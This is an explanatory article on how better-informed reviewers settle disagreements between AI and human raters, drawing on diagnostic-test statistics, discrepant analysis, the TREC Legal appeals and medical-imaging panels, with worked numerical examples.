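# Adjudicating disagreements between AI raters and human raters with better-informed reviewers

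## What it means to adjudicate a disagreement between a model and a human

Adjudication is a further judgment that decides which of two conflicting ratings of the same item stands. When an AI system and a person rate something differently, such as a scan, a chatbot's answer or a benchmark question, researchers pass the item to a better-informed reviewer. This reviewer has time, evidence, expertise or a chance to discuss the item that the first person lacked. The method has become important because AI systems now often perform about as well as the people whose labels serve as their answer key, so when a system's rating differs from the key, either could be wrong.

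In BEGIN, a dataset of replies written by dialogue systems, each reply comes with a passage, typically from Wikipedia, and a label for whether the passage supports the reply. One passage describes Hillary Clinton as "the nominee of the Democratic Party for president of the United States in 2016", and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labels this reply 0, for unsupported. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) gave the item to two large language models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, using four differently worded prompts. The averaged outputs gave a probability of 0.98 that the passage supports the reply. Two experts then read the item without seeing the label or the models' answer, and they agreed with the models.

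That looks clear, but the way the 0 was produced makes it a little less so. Three annotators, trained in two pilot studies, sorted BEGIN's replies into "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and the majority vote became the label. TRUE, a larger benchmark that includes BEGIN, later merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single 0. So the 0 may stand for a milder judgment than "wrong", and one of the three annotators may have voted the other way.

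A rater is a person, group or system that assigns a label, which can be a category, grade or verdict. In the Clinton case, the two language models together are the model rater, BEGIN's annotators are the first human rater, and the two experts are the reviewer. The items that the model rater and the first human rater labeled differently form the disagreement set. The rest form the agreement set, which can include shared errors, where both raters gave the same wrong label.

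### Why agreement cannot show that the model is better

Each item has a true label *t*, a human label *h* and a model label *m*. A rater's accuracy is the share of items on which its label equals *t*. Usually nobody knows *t*, so benchmark builders use *h* in its place and report how often *m* equals *h*. The humans then score 100% by definition, and every disagreement counts as the model's error. The model can tie with its human raters on such a test but can't beat them, and on the Clinton item its correct label is marked wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) acknowledges that the accuracy figures in its own tables measure agreement with annotators.

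Medical statisticians use more careful terms for this. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. The standard must not take the new test's result into account. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test marks positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test marks negative. The FDA reserves both terms for comparisons with a reference standard. When a test is compared with anything weaker, the FDA calls the results of the same calculations "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead.

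The guidance includes a worked example of 220 people, each examined with a new test, a fallible comparison test and a reference standard. The counts give the following scores, depending on which result is treated as correct.

| | Comparison test as truth | Reference standard as truth |
|---|---|---|
| New test: positives it found | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |
| New test: negatives it found | 171 of 176 (97.2%) | 168 of 169 (99.4%) |
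| New test: all results right | 211 of 220 (95.9%) | 212 of 220 (96.4%) |
| Comparison test: all results right | 220 of 220 (100%) | 205 of 220 (93.2%) |

The new test is more accurate than the comparison test, by seven people in 220, but treating the comparison test as truth makes the new test look less accurate. A model scored against human labels is like the new test in the left-hand column. FDA points out that agreement will be poor if the new test is better than the comparison test, but may also be poor because the new test is worse. No statistical technique can determine which is the case from the agreement figures.

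Cohen's kappa doesn't get around this, although it is the usual statistic for reporting how well raters agree. It corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of items "supported" at random. They will agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two raters with these same label rates are observed to agree on 91% of items, kappa is only 0.5.

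One pair of raters can have higher raw agreement than another but a lower kappa. Two expert coders in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) agreed on 77.5% of labels, with a kappa of 0.58. Two people who labelled the errors in failed runs of AI agents for *AlphaDiana* (2026) agreed 86.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.472. *AlphaDiana* also compares a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with those two people and finds average agreement of 88.0% and a kappa of 0.538. So the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. Kappa can be the same whether the model shares their blind spots or catches things that one of them missed.

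Faulty labels can also hide which of two models is better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares JEV, a low-cost judging model, with GPT-6 on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up content. Human reviewers re-examined 240 of the answers. JEV had 30 errors and GPT-6 had 32 by the original labels, but JEV had 10 and GPT-6 had 4 by the corrected labels.

Having several annotators per item partly eases this problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and tests whether the model or the omitted annotator agrees more closely with the rest. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a statistical test and an allowance for the higher cost of human work. A model can therefore beat an individual annotator, but it still can't beat the group, because each round treats the remaining annotators'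 labels as correct.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to derive an upper bound on average human accuracy and a lower bound on the model's from agreement data alone, without observing the true labels. The upper bound assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two annotators who are each right with probability *p* will then both be right, and so agree, on at least *p*² of the items. Average human accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of average pairwise agreement. For example, if a large pool of annotators agree pairwise on 81% of items, the average annotator is right on at most 90%. If a model matches the majority label on 92% of items, and 92% is a lower bound on its accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

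For the floor to hold, Xu and colleagues have to assume that on items where the majority label is wrong, the model picks the true label more often than any particular wrong one. In a task with two labels, this means the model is right on more than half of the items that the human majority got wrong. A model that learned from those humans' labels may well have learned their mistakes too, so one would want a reviewer to check whether it did.

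### The four parts of a review

Anyone who sets up such a review has to select the items, choose the reviewer, and decide how to present each item and how the verdicts will count. Studies that seem similar can differ on all four.

Studies differ in how they select items for adjudication. Nahum and colleagues sent their experts every item in the test sample on which model and label differed, however unsure the model was. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a pool of items, capped at 100, on which the dataset label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. The pool in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, holds 834 sections. In 402 of them the human annotators disagreed with one another, and in 389 only GPT-5 had flagged an error. Another 35 contain errors that the researchers had planted and everyone had missed. Those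 35 are close to control items, which are undisputed or known-answer items mixed in with the disputed ones. Controls help to show whether a reviewer is reading carefully or just siding with whoever objected.

The studies also differ in who reviewed the disagreements. Nahum and colleagues used two of the paper's own authors, who knew the labelling guidelines well. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* used an AI engineer and a research assistant, who talked over their differences as "two ordinary individuals". They had the advantage of discussion, but it is less clear that they had more expertise than the people who made the labels.

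The main choice in presenting items for review is whether to blind the reviewer to the earlier ratings and who gave them. Nahum and colleagues shuffled the items and hid both labels, which was sensible because they were testing their own method. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* the reviewers saw the dataset label, each model's reasons and the passages it had marked. In medicine, *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* notes that the STARD 2015 checklist for reporting test accuracy studies includes an item on whether the test readers were masked (blinded).

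How labels are counted can decide the result. Nahum and colleagues use the experts' verdict as the final "gold" label where the model and the dataset differed, and keep the original label everywhere else, which leaves the items they agreed on unreviewed. When its two reviewers cannot agree, *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* takes a majority vote over five labels (the dataset's, the two models' and the two reviewers'). If there are only two possible labels, the divided reviewers cancel each other out. Two models that both oppose the dataset label then win by three votes to two, so the models under test determine the label they are scored against.

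### The four things a reviewer can find

A reviewer of a disputed item may find that the model was wrong, the human was wrong, both were wrong, or the question was ill-defined.

When a question has a correct answer and only two possible labels, one of two disagreeing raters must be right, but with more labels both can be wrong. Nahum and colleagues encountered this problem with SummEval, a benchmark in which people grade summaries from 1 to 5. A human may give a summary a 2 and the model a 5 when the experts settle on 3. They therefore asked which rating was closer to the experts', and allowed a tie when the experts' rating fell exactly halfway between the two.

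A question is ill-defined when the instructions, the categories or the item itself leave more than one answer defensible. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the experts still disagreed on a very small number of items after discussion, and the researchers suggest that these may reflect inherent variation in labelling rather than clear mistakes. Even the Clinton item is slightly ambiguous, because a strict rater might hold that "she" leaves open who the nominee is and mark the reply "neutral". It would be a stretch to call that the better reading, but a form with only two options would not let a reviewer choose it. If the reviewer has to pick one of the two original labels, an item with no single right answer is recorded as an error by one of the raters.

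### Three claims that are easy to run together

The experts' verdict on the Clinton item supports the claim that this label was wrong. Supporting that claim takes only one item and a trustworthy reviewer. The model doesn't have to be accurate. In a two-label dataset, a coin flip would contradict about half of the wrong labels, and a reviewer could then confirm those errors one by one.

Showing that a model is more accurate than these raters takes more than showing that it was right about some disputed items. It takes a count over many items that includes the model's own mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* reviewed 46 records that had counted against one or both of two models. The annotators were at fault in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors and in 10 of o3-mini's 35, but for both models most of the disputed records were still the model's mistakes. The claim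 also depends on which humans are meant. The "average annotator" of Xu and colleagues is one person drawn at random from the pool, and the majority vote of the same pool may well be more accurate.

Showing that the model is more accurate than humans at their best requires a source of truth that doesn't rest on the experts' reading of the same item, such as a biopsy, or clinical follow-up that shows years later whether the patient had the disease. In the Clinton case, the experts also reached the right answer, without seeing the model's. Their verdict is the reason for thinking that the model was right, so it can't also show that the model is better than they are. If their verdict counts as truth, the experts score 100% and the model can at most tie, just as it can at most tie less-qualified raters when their labels count as truth.

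## What reviewing only the disagreements can show

If a reviewer who is always right checks every item on which a model and a human disagreed, the verdicts are enough to work out which of the two is more accurate and by how many percentage points, but not how accurate either one is. Real reviewers make mistakes, which can change the answer.

### How the disputes give the gap in accuracy

Suppose a model and a human each sort 1,000 chatbot replies into "supported" and "unsupported". They agree on 800 replies and disagree on 200. A better-informed reviewer finds that the model was right in 120 of the disputes and the human in the other 80.

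On each agreed reply the two raters gave the same label, so they were either both right or both wrong. Call the number on which both were right *R*. The model then has *R* + 120 correct labels and the human has *R* + 80. Nobody knows *R*, but it drops out of the difference. The model leads by 40 labels in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. In general:

model's accuracy − human's accuracy = (disputes the model won − disputes the human won) / all items

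The raters' accuracy covers all 1,000 replies, so the difference in disputes won is divided by 1,000. This gives the model a lead of 4 percentage points, though someone who hears that it won 60% of the disputes and the human 40% might think the lead is 20 points.

In the FDA's example of 220 people, the new test and the comparison test gave different results for nine people, and the new test was right about eight of them. The formula gives (8 − 1) / 220, or 3.2 percentage points, which matches the gap between the tests' 212 and 205 correct results.

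Luck is a poor explanation for the model's lead of 40 labels. McNemar's test, the usual test for two raters who have labelled the same items, uses only the disputes. If the raters were equally accurate, each of the 200 disputes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 120 to 80, in either direction, would be 0.0057. For a split of 110 to 90, the probability would be about 0.18, too high to be good evidence that one rater was more accurate. If the 1,000 replies are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the model's lead in that pool runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

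McNemar's test uses only the disputed items, so it would give the same p-value of 0.0057 if the 200 disputes came out of 10,000 replies, even though the model's lead would be only 0.4 points. A paper that reports only the p-value omits the size of the lead, which is more useful.

The formula still works when there are more than two labels, because a disputed item that both raters got wrong adds nothing to either score. But we can no longer find the human's wins by subtracting the model's wins from the number of disputes. If a paper reports only that the model was right in 120 of 200 disputes, the human may have been right in all, some or none of the other 80, and the model's lead could be anything from 4 to 12 points. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to answer "neither", and the paper needs to report how often the reviewer gave that answer.

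### What the agreed items can hide

The 4-point lead is compatible with very different levels of accuracy, depending on how many of the 800 agreed labels are wrong.

| Wrong labels among the 800 agreed replies | Model's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| 40 | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| 100 | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| 400 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

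A reviewer who sees only the disagreements cannot tell these cases apart. Anyone who reports 92% for the model assumes that the two raters never make the same mistake.

Claims about relative error also depend on how many errors the model and the human share, which can't be learned from the disputes. With no shared errors, the model makes 80 mistakes to the human's 120, or a third fewer. With 100 shared errors, it makes 180 to the human's 220, or only 18% fewer. Reviewing only the disputes can therefore show that the model is 4 points more accurate, but not that it cuts errors by a third.

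Sensitivity is even harder to determine. Suppose the raters are meant to catch unsupported replies. Both raters flagged 150 replies and both passed 650. Of the 120 disputes that the reviewers decided in the model's favor, 70 were over unsupported replies that the human had passed, and 50 were over sound replies that the human had flagged. Of the 80 they decided in the human's favor, 30 were over unsupported replies that the model had passed, and 50 were over sound replies that the model had flagged.

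Reviewing only the disagreements can't establish either rater's sensitivity, or even the gap between them, because it doesn't show how many unsupported replies both raters passed. If every agreed label is right, there are 250 unsupported replies (150 + 70 + 30), of which the model caught 220 (88%) and the human caught 180 (72%). If both raters also passed another 100 unsupported replies, the total rises to 350 and the sensitivities fall to 63% and 51%. The model's lead in sensitivity then shrinks from 16 points to about 11, while its lead in accuracy stays at 4 points.

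The ratio of the two sensitivities doesn't depend on how many unsupported replies both raters missed, because both sensitivities have the same denominator. The model caught 1.22 times as many unsupported replies as the human (220 / 180). Before relying on this ratio, someone has to confirm that the 150 replies both raters flagged are unsupported. That is much less work than reading the 650 that both passed, which makes the ratio attractive when the raters are looking for something rare.

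A lead in accuracy may also fail to carry over to another set of items, even if neither rater changes. In the FDA's example, 23% of the people have the condition. The guidance then recalculates the example for a population in which 7% have it, keeping each test's accuracy the same among people with the condition and among people without it. By the formula, the new test's lead falls from 3.2 points to 2.2, because its advantage is 7.8 points among people who have the condition and only 1.8 among those who don't. Similarly, a model that beats annotators on a test set with many difficult or faulty items may have a smaller lead on ordinary ones, or none.

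The guidance says that resolving the disputes can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. The second part is too strong if it refers to accuracy among the people studied, because resolving the disputes gives that difference exactly. An appendix correctly makes the narrower claim that, without further information, nobody can estimate the relative size of the difference or generalize it to another population.

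### Checking a sample of the agreed items

To learn about shared errors, the reviewer also has to check some of the agreed replies, though a random sample is enough. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 of the 800 agreed replies and finds that 5 have the wrong label. The best estimate is then that 40 of the 800 are wrong. On that estimate, the model has 760 + 120 correct labels, for an accuracy of 88%, and the human has 760 + 80, or 84%.

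The weighting is essential. Of the 300 replies the reviewer has now looked at, the model was right on 215 (95 + 120) and the human on 175 (95 + 80). Dividing by 300 would give accuracies of 72% and 58%. Both are far too low, and the model's lead is more than three times its correct size, because the reviewed replies include all of the disputes but only an eighth of the agreed replies. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and the FDA warns that the simple formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased results when the reference standard is applied to only a selected part of the sample.

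A sample of 100 also leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If 5 in 100 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels among the agreed replies runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, or from about 13 replies to about 90. The model's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 83% to 91%. The human's would be 4 points lower in each case, since a shared error costs both raters the same. The approximate standard error of either accuracy is:

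(agreed items / all items) × √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *m*)

Here *e* is the share of sampled agreed items that turn out to be wrong, and *m* is the number sampled. In the example, the formula gives 0.8 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or 1.7 points. The 1,000 replies are also a sample, but allowing for that raises the figure only to 1.9 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of agreed replies reviewed. Reviewing 400 of them instead of 100 would at least halve the 1.7 points.

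Finding no errors in a sample of the replies that both raters passed doesn't rule out errors in the rest. Suppose the reviewer reads 100 of the 650 such replies and all of them are sound. A true error rate of about 3% would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty, and 3% of 650 is about 19 unsupported replies. If both raters did miss that many, the model's sensitivity is about 82%, not 88%. When unsupported replies are rare, a few shared misses among many passed replies can change sensitivity a lot, and a small sample will probably contain none of them.

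Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the estimates and standard errors for this design in diagnostic testing. Their example uses invented data on 3,000 specimens, each tested with both a new test and an imperfect comparison test. A perfect but expensive third test is then applied to 200 randomly chosen specimens from each of the four combinations of results.

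| New test / comparison test | Specimens | Estimated share with the disease | Estimated number with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive / positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive / negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative / positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative / negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test detected 1,710 + 240 of the estimated 2,040 diseased specimens, so its sensitivity is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Measured against the comparison test alone, it would have been 90%. If the researchers had examined only the disputed specimens and assumed both tests were right wherever they agreed, they would have counted 1,800 + 240 detections and only 30 misses, for a sensitivity of 98.6%. That is 3 points too high, mainly because it leaves out the 60 diseased specimens that both tests missed.

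The sampling also saves work. The design needs 800 runs of the expensive test, while Hawkins and colleagues calculate that checking the new test directly against the expensive one would take about 1,450 runs to reach the same precision. Sampling should save work in much the same way when an expert's review replaces the expensive test, although few experts will be as reliable as that test.

### Discrepant analysis in microbiology

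Microbiologists argued about this in the 1990s, when laboratories were adopting nucleic acid amplification tests, which copy a microbe's genetic material until there is enough to detect. The established method for detecting the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the organism from the specimen. Culture misses some infections, and whenever an amplification test detected one of these, researchers comparing the test with culture counted the result as a false positive.

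The popular remedy was discrepant analysis, also known as discrepant resolution. The laboratory runs the new test and culture on every specimen, then runs a further test on those with differing results. If the further test contradicts culture, the laboratory corrects the culture result. It then recalculates the new test's sensitivity and specificity from the corrected results.

In the FDA's example, retesting the nine disputed people and correcting the comparison test's eight errors raises the agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%. Both tests were wrong about another seven people, six of whom had the condition, and discrepant analysis counts all seven as correct. Sensitivity is overstated even more, at 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, when the true figure is 86.3%. The FDA's guidance calls the procedure "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an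 unreliable comparison test.

In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu used a published example to argue that the method can overestimate sensitivity and specificity by enough to matter clinically. He also called it unscientific, because it breaks the rule that a new test must not help to determine who really has the disease. Discrepant analysis corrects an error in a culture result only if the new test disagreed with that result.

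The objection about bias is the stronger of the two. The design that includes a sample of agreed specimens also lets the new test's results influence which specimens get a further test, but its estimates are unbiased because every specimen has a known chance of selection and the weighting accounts for it. Discrepant analysis is flawed because it gives agreed specimens no chance of selection.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998) gave the method a qualified defense in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They studied the version that retests only specimens with a positive new test and a negative culture, and compared it with the practical alternative at the time, which was to rely on culture alone. They concluded that the bias in the specificity estimate is small and generally less than under that alternative. But they found that the sensitivity estimate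 depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have chlamydia. A new test detects 90 of the infections and culture detects 70. Both tests detect 63, and both miss 3. The new test never gives a false positive. Measured against culture, its specificity is 97.1%, because 27 real infections that culture missed count as false positives. Retesting those 27 people raises the estimate to 100%, which is correct. The new test's estimated sensitivity is then 92.8% (90 of 97 known infections), slightly above the true 90%.

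Now suppose that culture also gives a false positive for 9 of the 900 uninfected people, a specificity of 99%. The new test is negative for all nine, and nobody retests them because the procedure covers only people who test positive on the new test. They therefore count as infections that the new test missed, and its estimated sensitivity drops to 90 of 106, or 84.9%. Lowering culture's specificity from 100% to 99% has changed the estimate from 3 points too high to 5 points too low.

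Lipman and Astles (1998) found in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the bias is usually upward. Its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on the share of abnormal specimens, and a low share particularly affects the estimate of sensitivity. Suppose a new test detects 7 of 10 infections, culture detects the other 3, and five contaminated specimens are positive on both tests. Discrepant analysis counts those five as infections that the new test detected, so the test's sensitivity appears to be 80% (12 of 15) when it is really 70%. If there were 300 infections and the new test detected 210, the same five specimens would raise the estimate only to 70.5%.

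Discrepant analysis is sometimes better than doing nothing. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical test whose sensitivity is 98% but appears to be 67.1% because of errors in the comparison test. Discrepant analysis raises the estimate, which may bring it closer to the true value or make it too high. They show that either estimate can be the less biased one, depending on how the errors are distributed. A researcher who has checked only the disagreements doesn't know that distribution.

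### A coin toss also raises the score

The model in the example matches the human's label on 800 of 1,000 replies, so it scores 80% against the human's labels. If someone settled each of the 200 disagreements by tossing a coin, and replaced the human's label with the model's on heads, about 100 labels would change. The model would then match about 900 of the revised labels, for an expected score of 90%.

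Settling the disagreements by coin flip raises the score, even though the coin carries no information about the replies. Disputed items can turn into matches, but agreed items aren't reviewed, so they can't turn into mismatches. The FDA makes the same point about diagnostic tests, noting that even a coin flip will improve the apparent agreement.

A perfect reviewer would have raised the model's score from 80% to 92%, but a coin would be expected to raise it to 90%. "The model's score rose from 80% to 92% after expert review" therefore sounds much more impressive than it is. The model's lead over the human distinguishes a good reviewer from a coin far better than the model's score does. After the coin tosses, the human's expected score against the new key is also 90%, so the expected lead is zero. After the perfect review, the human scores 88%, so the model leads by 4 points.

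Readers can often recover the lead when a paper reports only the model's scores. With two labels and a verdict on every dispute:

model's lead = 2 × score after review − score before review − 100%

This gives 184 − 80 − 100 = 4 points for the perfect reviewer and 180 − 80 − 100 = 0 points for the coin. If the model's score rises from 80% to 88%, the result is −4 points, so the review shows that the human was more accurate even though the model's score increased.

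### Reporting the results of a review

The FDA advises researchers to report the original table of results unrevised. If they retest the specimens on which the tests disagreed, they should show those results separately. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, they need to retest with a reference standard and include at least some of the specimens on which the original tests agreed.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues, 2023) reports the panel's overall accuracy and covers its disagreements with the comparison method in a separate table. The study tested 1,544 samples of joint fluid with the panel, which detects the genetic material of many microbes at once, and compared its results for organisms with culture. Overall sensitivity was 90.5% and specificity was 99.6%. Further tests confirmed 76 of the 79 results in which the panel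 had detected something that the comparison method had not, and the other three were inconclusive. Of 20 results in which the panel had missed something that culture found, further tests supported culture in 14 and the panel in 2.

Esteban and colleagues didn't use these findings to recalculate the panel's performance. A recalculated sensitivity figure would have assumed that the agreed results were all correct. The findings do show that most of the panel's apparent false alarms were probably real detections, although the further tests mostly used the same kind of technology as the panel and may share some of its errors.

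Other studies still revise their figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 disputed results, 34 of which remained unresolved. It then reports that positive percent agreement "improved to 95.3%". Resolving disputes this way could only raise that figure or leave it unchanged.

A majority vote among three tests can amount to reviewing only the disagreements. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses and, for four of the viruses, used a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed. The result that two of the three tests supported became the new standard. Where the first two tests agreed, they already had a majority, so a third test could not have changed the result. This is discrepant analysis, and it overstates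 the accuracy of both tests because it counts their shared errors as correct. But the study measured both tests against the same standard, so their shared errors cancel when one compares their overall accuracy, and the difference between them is as reliable as the third test.

Reviewing only the disagreements between a model and a human rater is enough to establish how many disputes each side won, how many neither won, and the gap in accuracy between them. Measuring the model's accuracy also requires reviewing items on which the two agreed.

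### When the parties choose what to appeal

All of these calculations require the reviewer to see every dispute or a random sample of them. Some reviews instead let an interested party choose which disputes the reviewer sees. The 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations of search technology, did this. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a mock lawsuit in which eleven teams searched 847,791 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. For each of seven requests, the teams had to find the "responsive" documents, the legal term for those the opposing side was entitled to see.

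Assessors labelled a sample of the documents for each request. The organizers drew the sample from every combination of team results, including documents that no team had retrieved. Teams could then appeal any label they thought was wrong. A senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, made the final decision on each appeal, and labels that nobody appealed stood.

In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) report that the first assessors, law students and contract attorneys, labelled 49,285 documents. The teams appealed 2,976 of these labels, and the Topic Authorities overturned 89% of the appealed labels. Some of the errors were obvious. For example, one assessor had marked an email about an $80 fantasy football debt as non-responsive to a request for documents about fantasy football.

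The teams presumably appealed where they expected to win, so the assessors were not necessarily at fault in 89% of all their disagreements with the teams. Suppose that the model's developers may appeal any of the 200 disputes in the earlier example. They appeal 110 and win 100, a success rate of 91%. The human's label stands in the other 90 disputes, although the model was right in 20 of them. The final key therefore credits each side with 100 wins, which hides the model's true lead of 4 points. The success rate on appeal also overstates the human's error rate in disputes, because the model was right in only 60% of the 200.

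Selective appeals can also distort a comparison between two teams. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 documents, 50 faulty labels count against team A alone and another 50 count against team B alone, and the teams are otherwise equal. Team A appeals all 50 of the labels that count against it, team B appeals only 10, and every appeal succeeds. The remaining 40 faulty labels still mark team B wrong and team A right, so team A ends up 8 points ahead because it put more work into its appeals, although the two teams are equally accurate.

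Grossman and Cormack argue that the first labels were about 95% accurate, since the teams had the opportunity and the incentive to appeal the wrong ones. But a team has no incentive to appeal a wrong label that helps its score, and it can't appeal an error it hasn't noticed. The number of appeals also varied greatly between requests. On one request, the teams appealed 374 of 603 "responsive" labels and won 363 of the appeals. On another, they appealed none of 6,860 "non-responsive" labels. It seems more likely that nobody looked for mistakes in those 6,860 documents than that the assessors made none. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they didn't examine the unappealed documents on which teams and assessors agreed. They expected few of these to be borderline, and said it would take a larger study to find out how many were.

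## What makes a reviewer better informed

A reviewer's verdict should replace the first human rating only if the reviewer is more likely to be right about the disputed item, which seniority doesn't guarantee. The reviewer needs something that would have prevented the first rater's mistake, and what that is depends on why the rater made it.

Some mistakes are slips, where the rater knows how to do the job but overlooks a sentence or a hairline fracture. Others happen because the rater lacks a fact, such as the result of an earlier scan, or lacks the skill to interpret what they are looking at. Occasionally a whole profession is wrong. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, so a panel of specialists with a month to discuss a patient would probably have made the same mistake as a junior doctor in a hurry. New evidence changed doctors' minds after researchers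 found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in ulcer patients.

More time mainly helps reviewers catch slips, since a rater who lacks a fact or a skill will usually still lack it an hour later. Discussion also helps them catch slips, and it can spread a fact or a skill that only one member of the group has. Greater expertise makes up for a lack of skill, but experts in a field tend to share its mistaken beliefs.

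### A second look and a discussion

Much of this method's history in AI comes from Google researchers building systems to read medical images. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. An earlier study by Gulshan and others had treated the majority vote of several graders as the correct grade. Krause and colleagues compared a majority vote with adjudication, in which three retina specialists graded the images independently, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

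Working alone, each specialist caught between 74% and 82% of the images that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote before discussion caught 88.1%. It missed 25 of the 210 images, and on 22 of those the majority had seen no retinopathy. Across all 1,813 images, discussion raised 97 grades above the majority vote and lowered 16 below it.

The same three specialists looked at the same photographs before and after the discussion, so the change came from looking again and hearing what colleagues had noticed. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the set, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 images. A retina specialist attributed 36% of these differences to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), 20% to artifacts such as dust on the lens, and 16% to disagreement over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a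 hemorrhage.

These figures treat the specialists' final consensus as the truth, although nobody checked it against another source. The specialists also discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so any mistake all three made went uncorrected.

Discussion also changed the standard the specialists applied. They settled on more precise boundaries between the grades, and each said afterwards that everyday practice is less precise. An ophthalmologist using the ordinary boundaries could therefore lose a dispute without having misread the photograph. The model may have had an advantage here, because Krause and colleagues tuned it on 3,737 images that specialists had graded by the same kind of adjudication. Even so, it performed only about as well as the individual ophthalmologists and specialists.

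### When a second panel disagrees

A panel can reach consensus and still be wrong. One way to check its consensus is to have a second panel with similar qualifications review the same cases. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, did this with 1,100 chest radiographs from five Indian hospitals. Three American radiologists from one group and three from another first looked for six findings in each image independently. Each panel then discussed its disagreements online for up to two rounds. The radiologists took turns revising their labels and leaving comments anonymously, to limit the influence of dominant colleagues. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

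Discussion resolved 88% of the disagreements within two rounds, but the two panels often settled on different answers. The study measured agreement between the panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Finding | Two individuals | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, positive if any reader says so | Two panels, after discussion |
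|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting improved agreement on every finding, but discussion added much only for fractures and edema. Agreement on nodules fell slightly after discussion because one panel was more inclined to hedge. Alpha makes these results look worse than a simple percentage would. Even where alpha is about 0.3, the panels gave the same answer on more than 70% of images, since most images were negative for any given finding. After discussion, though, one panel still marked 25 to 66 more images positive than the other did for each finding except fractures. The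 panels also discussed one image of a possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions, so whether a model's answer on that image counted as correct would depend on which panel graded it.

Duggan and colleagues divide the disputes into three types, which helps explain why discussion works better for some findings than for others. A detection dispute arises when one reader notices something that another missed. Nearly all the disputes about fractures were of this type. Once one radiologist pointed out a broken rib, the others generally accepted it, and almost every disputed fracture ended as "present". Counting a fracture as present whenever any reader reported one produced as much agreement between the panels as discussion did.

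In a threshold dispute, the readers see the same thing but disagree about whether it is pronounced enough to count. A measurement sometimes settles the dispute. In one case, a radiologist who was outvoted two to one measured the width of the heart relative to the chest and persuaded the other two. These disputes lasted longer without a measurement. Even when a panel agrees on a cutoff, it may just be adopting a convention that another panel doesn't share.

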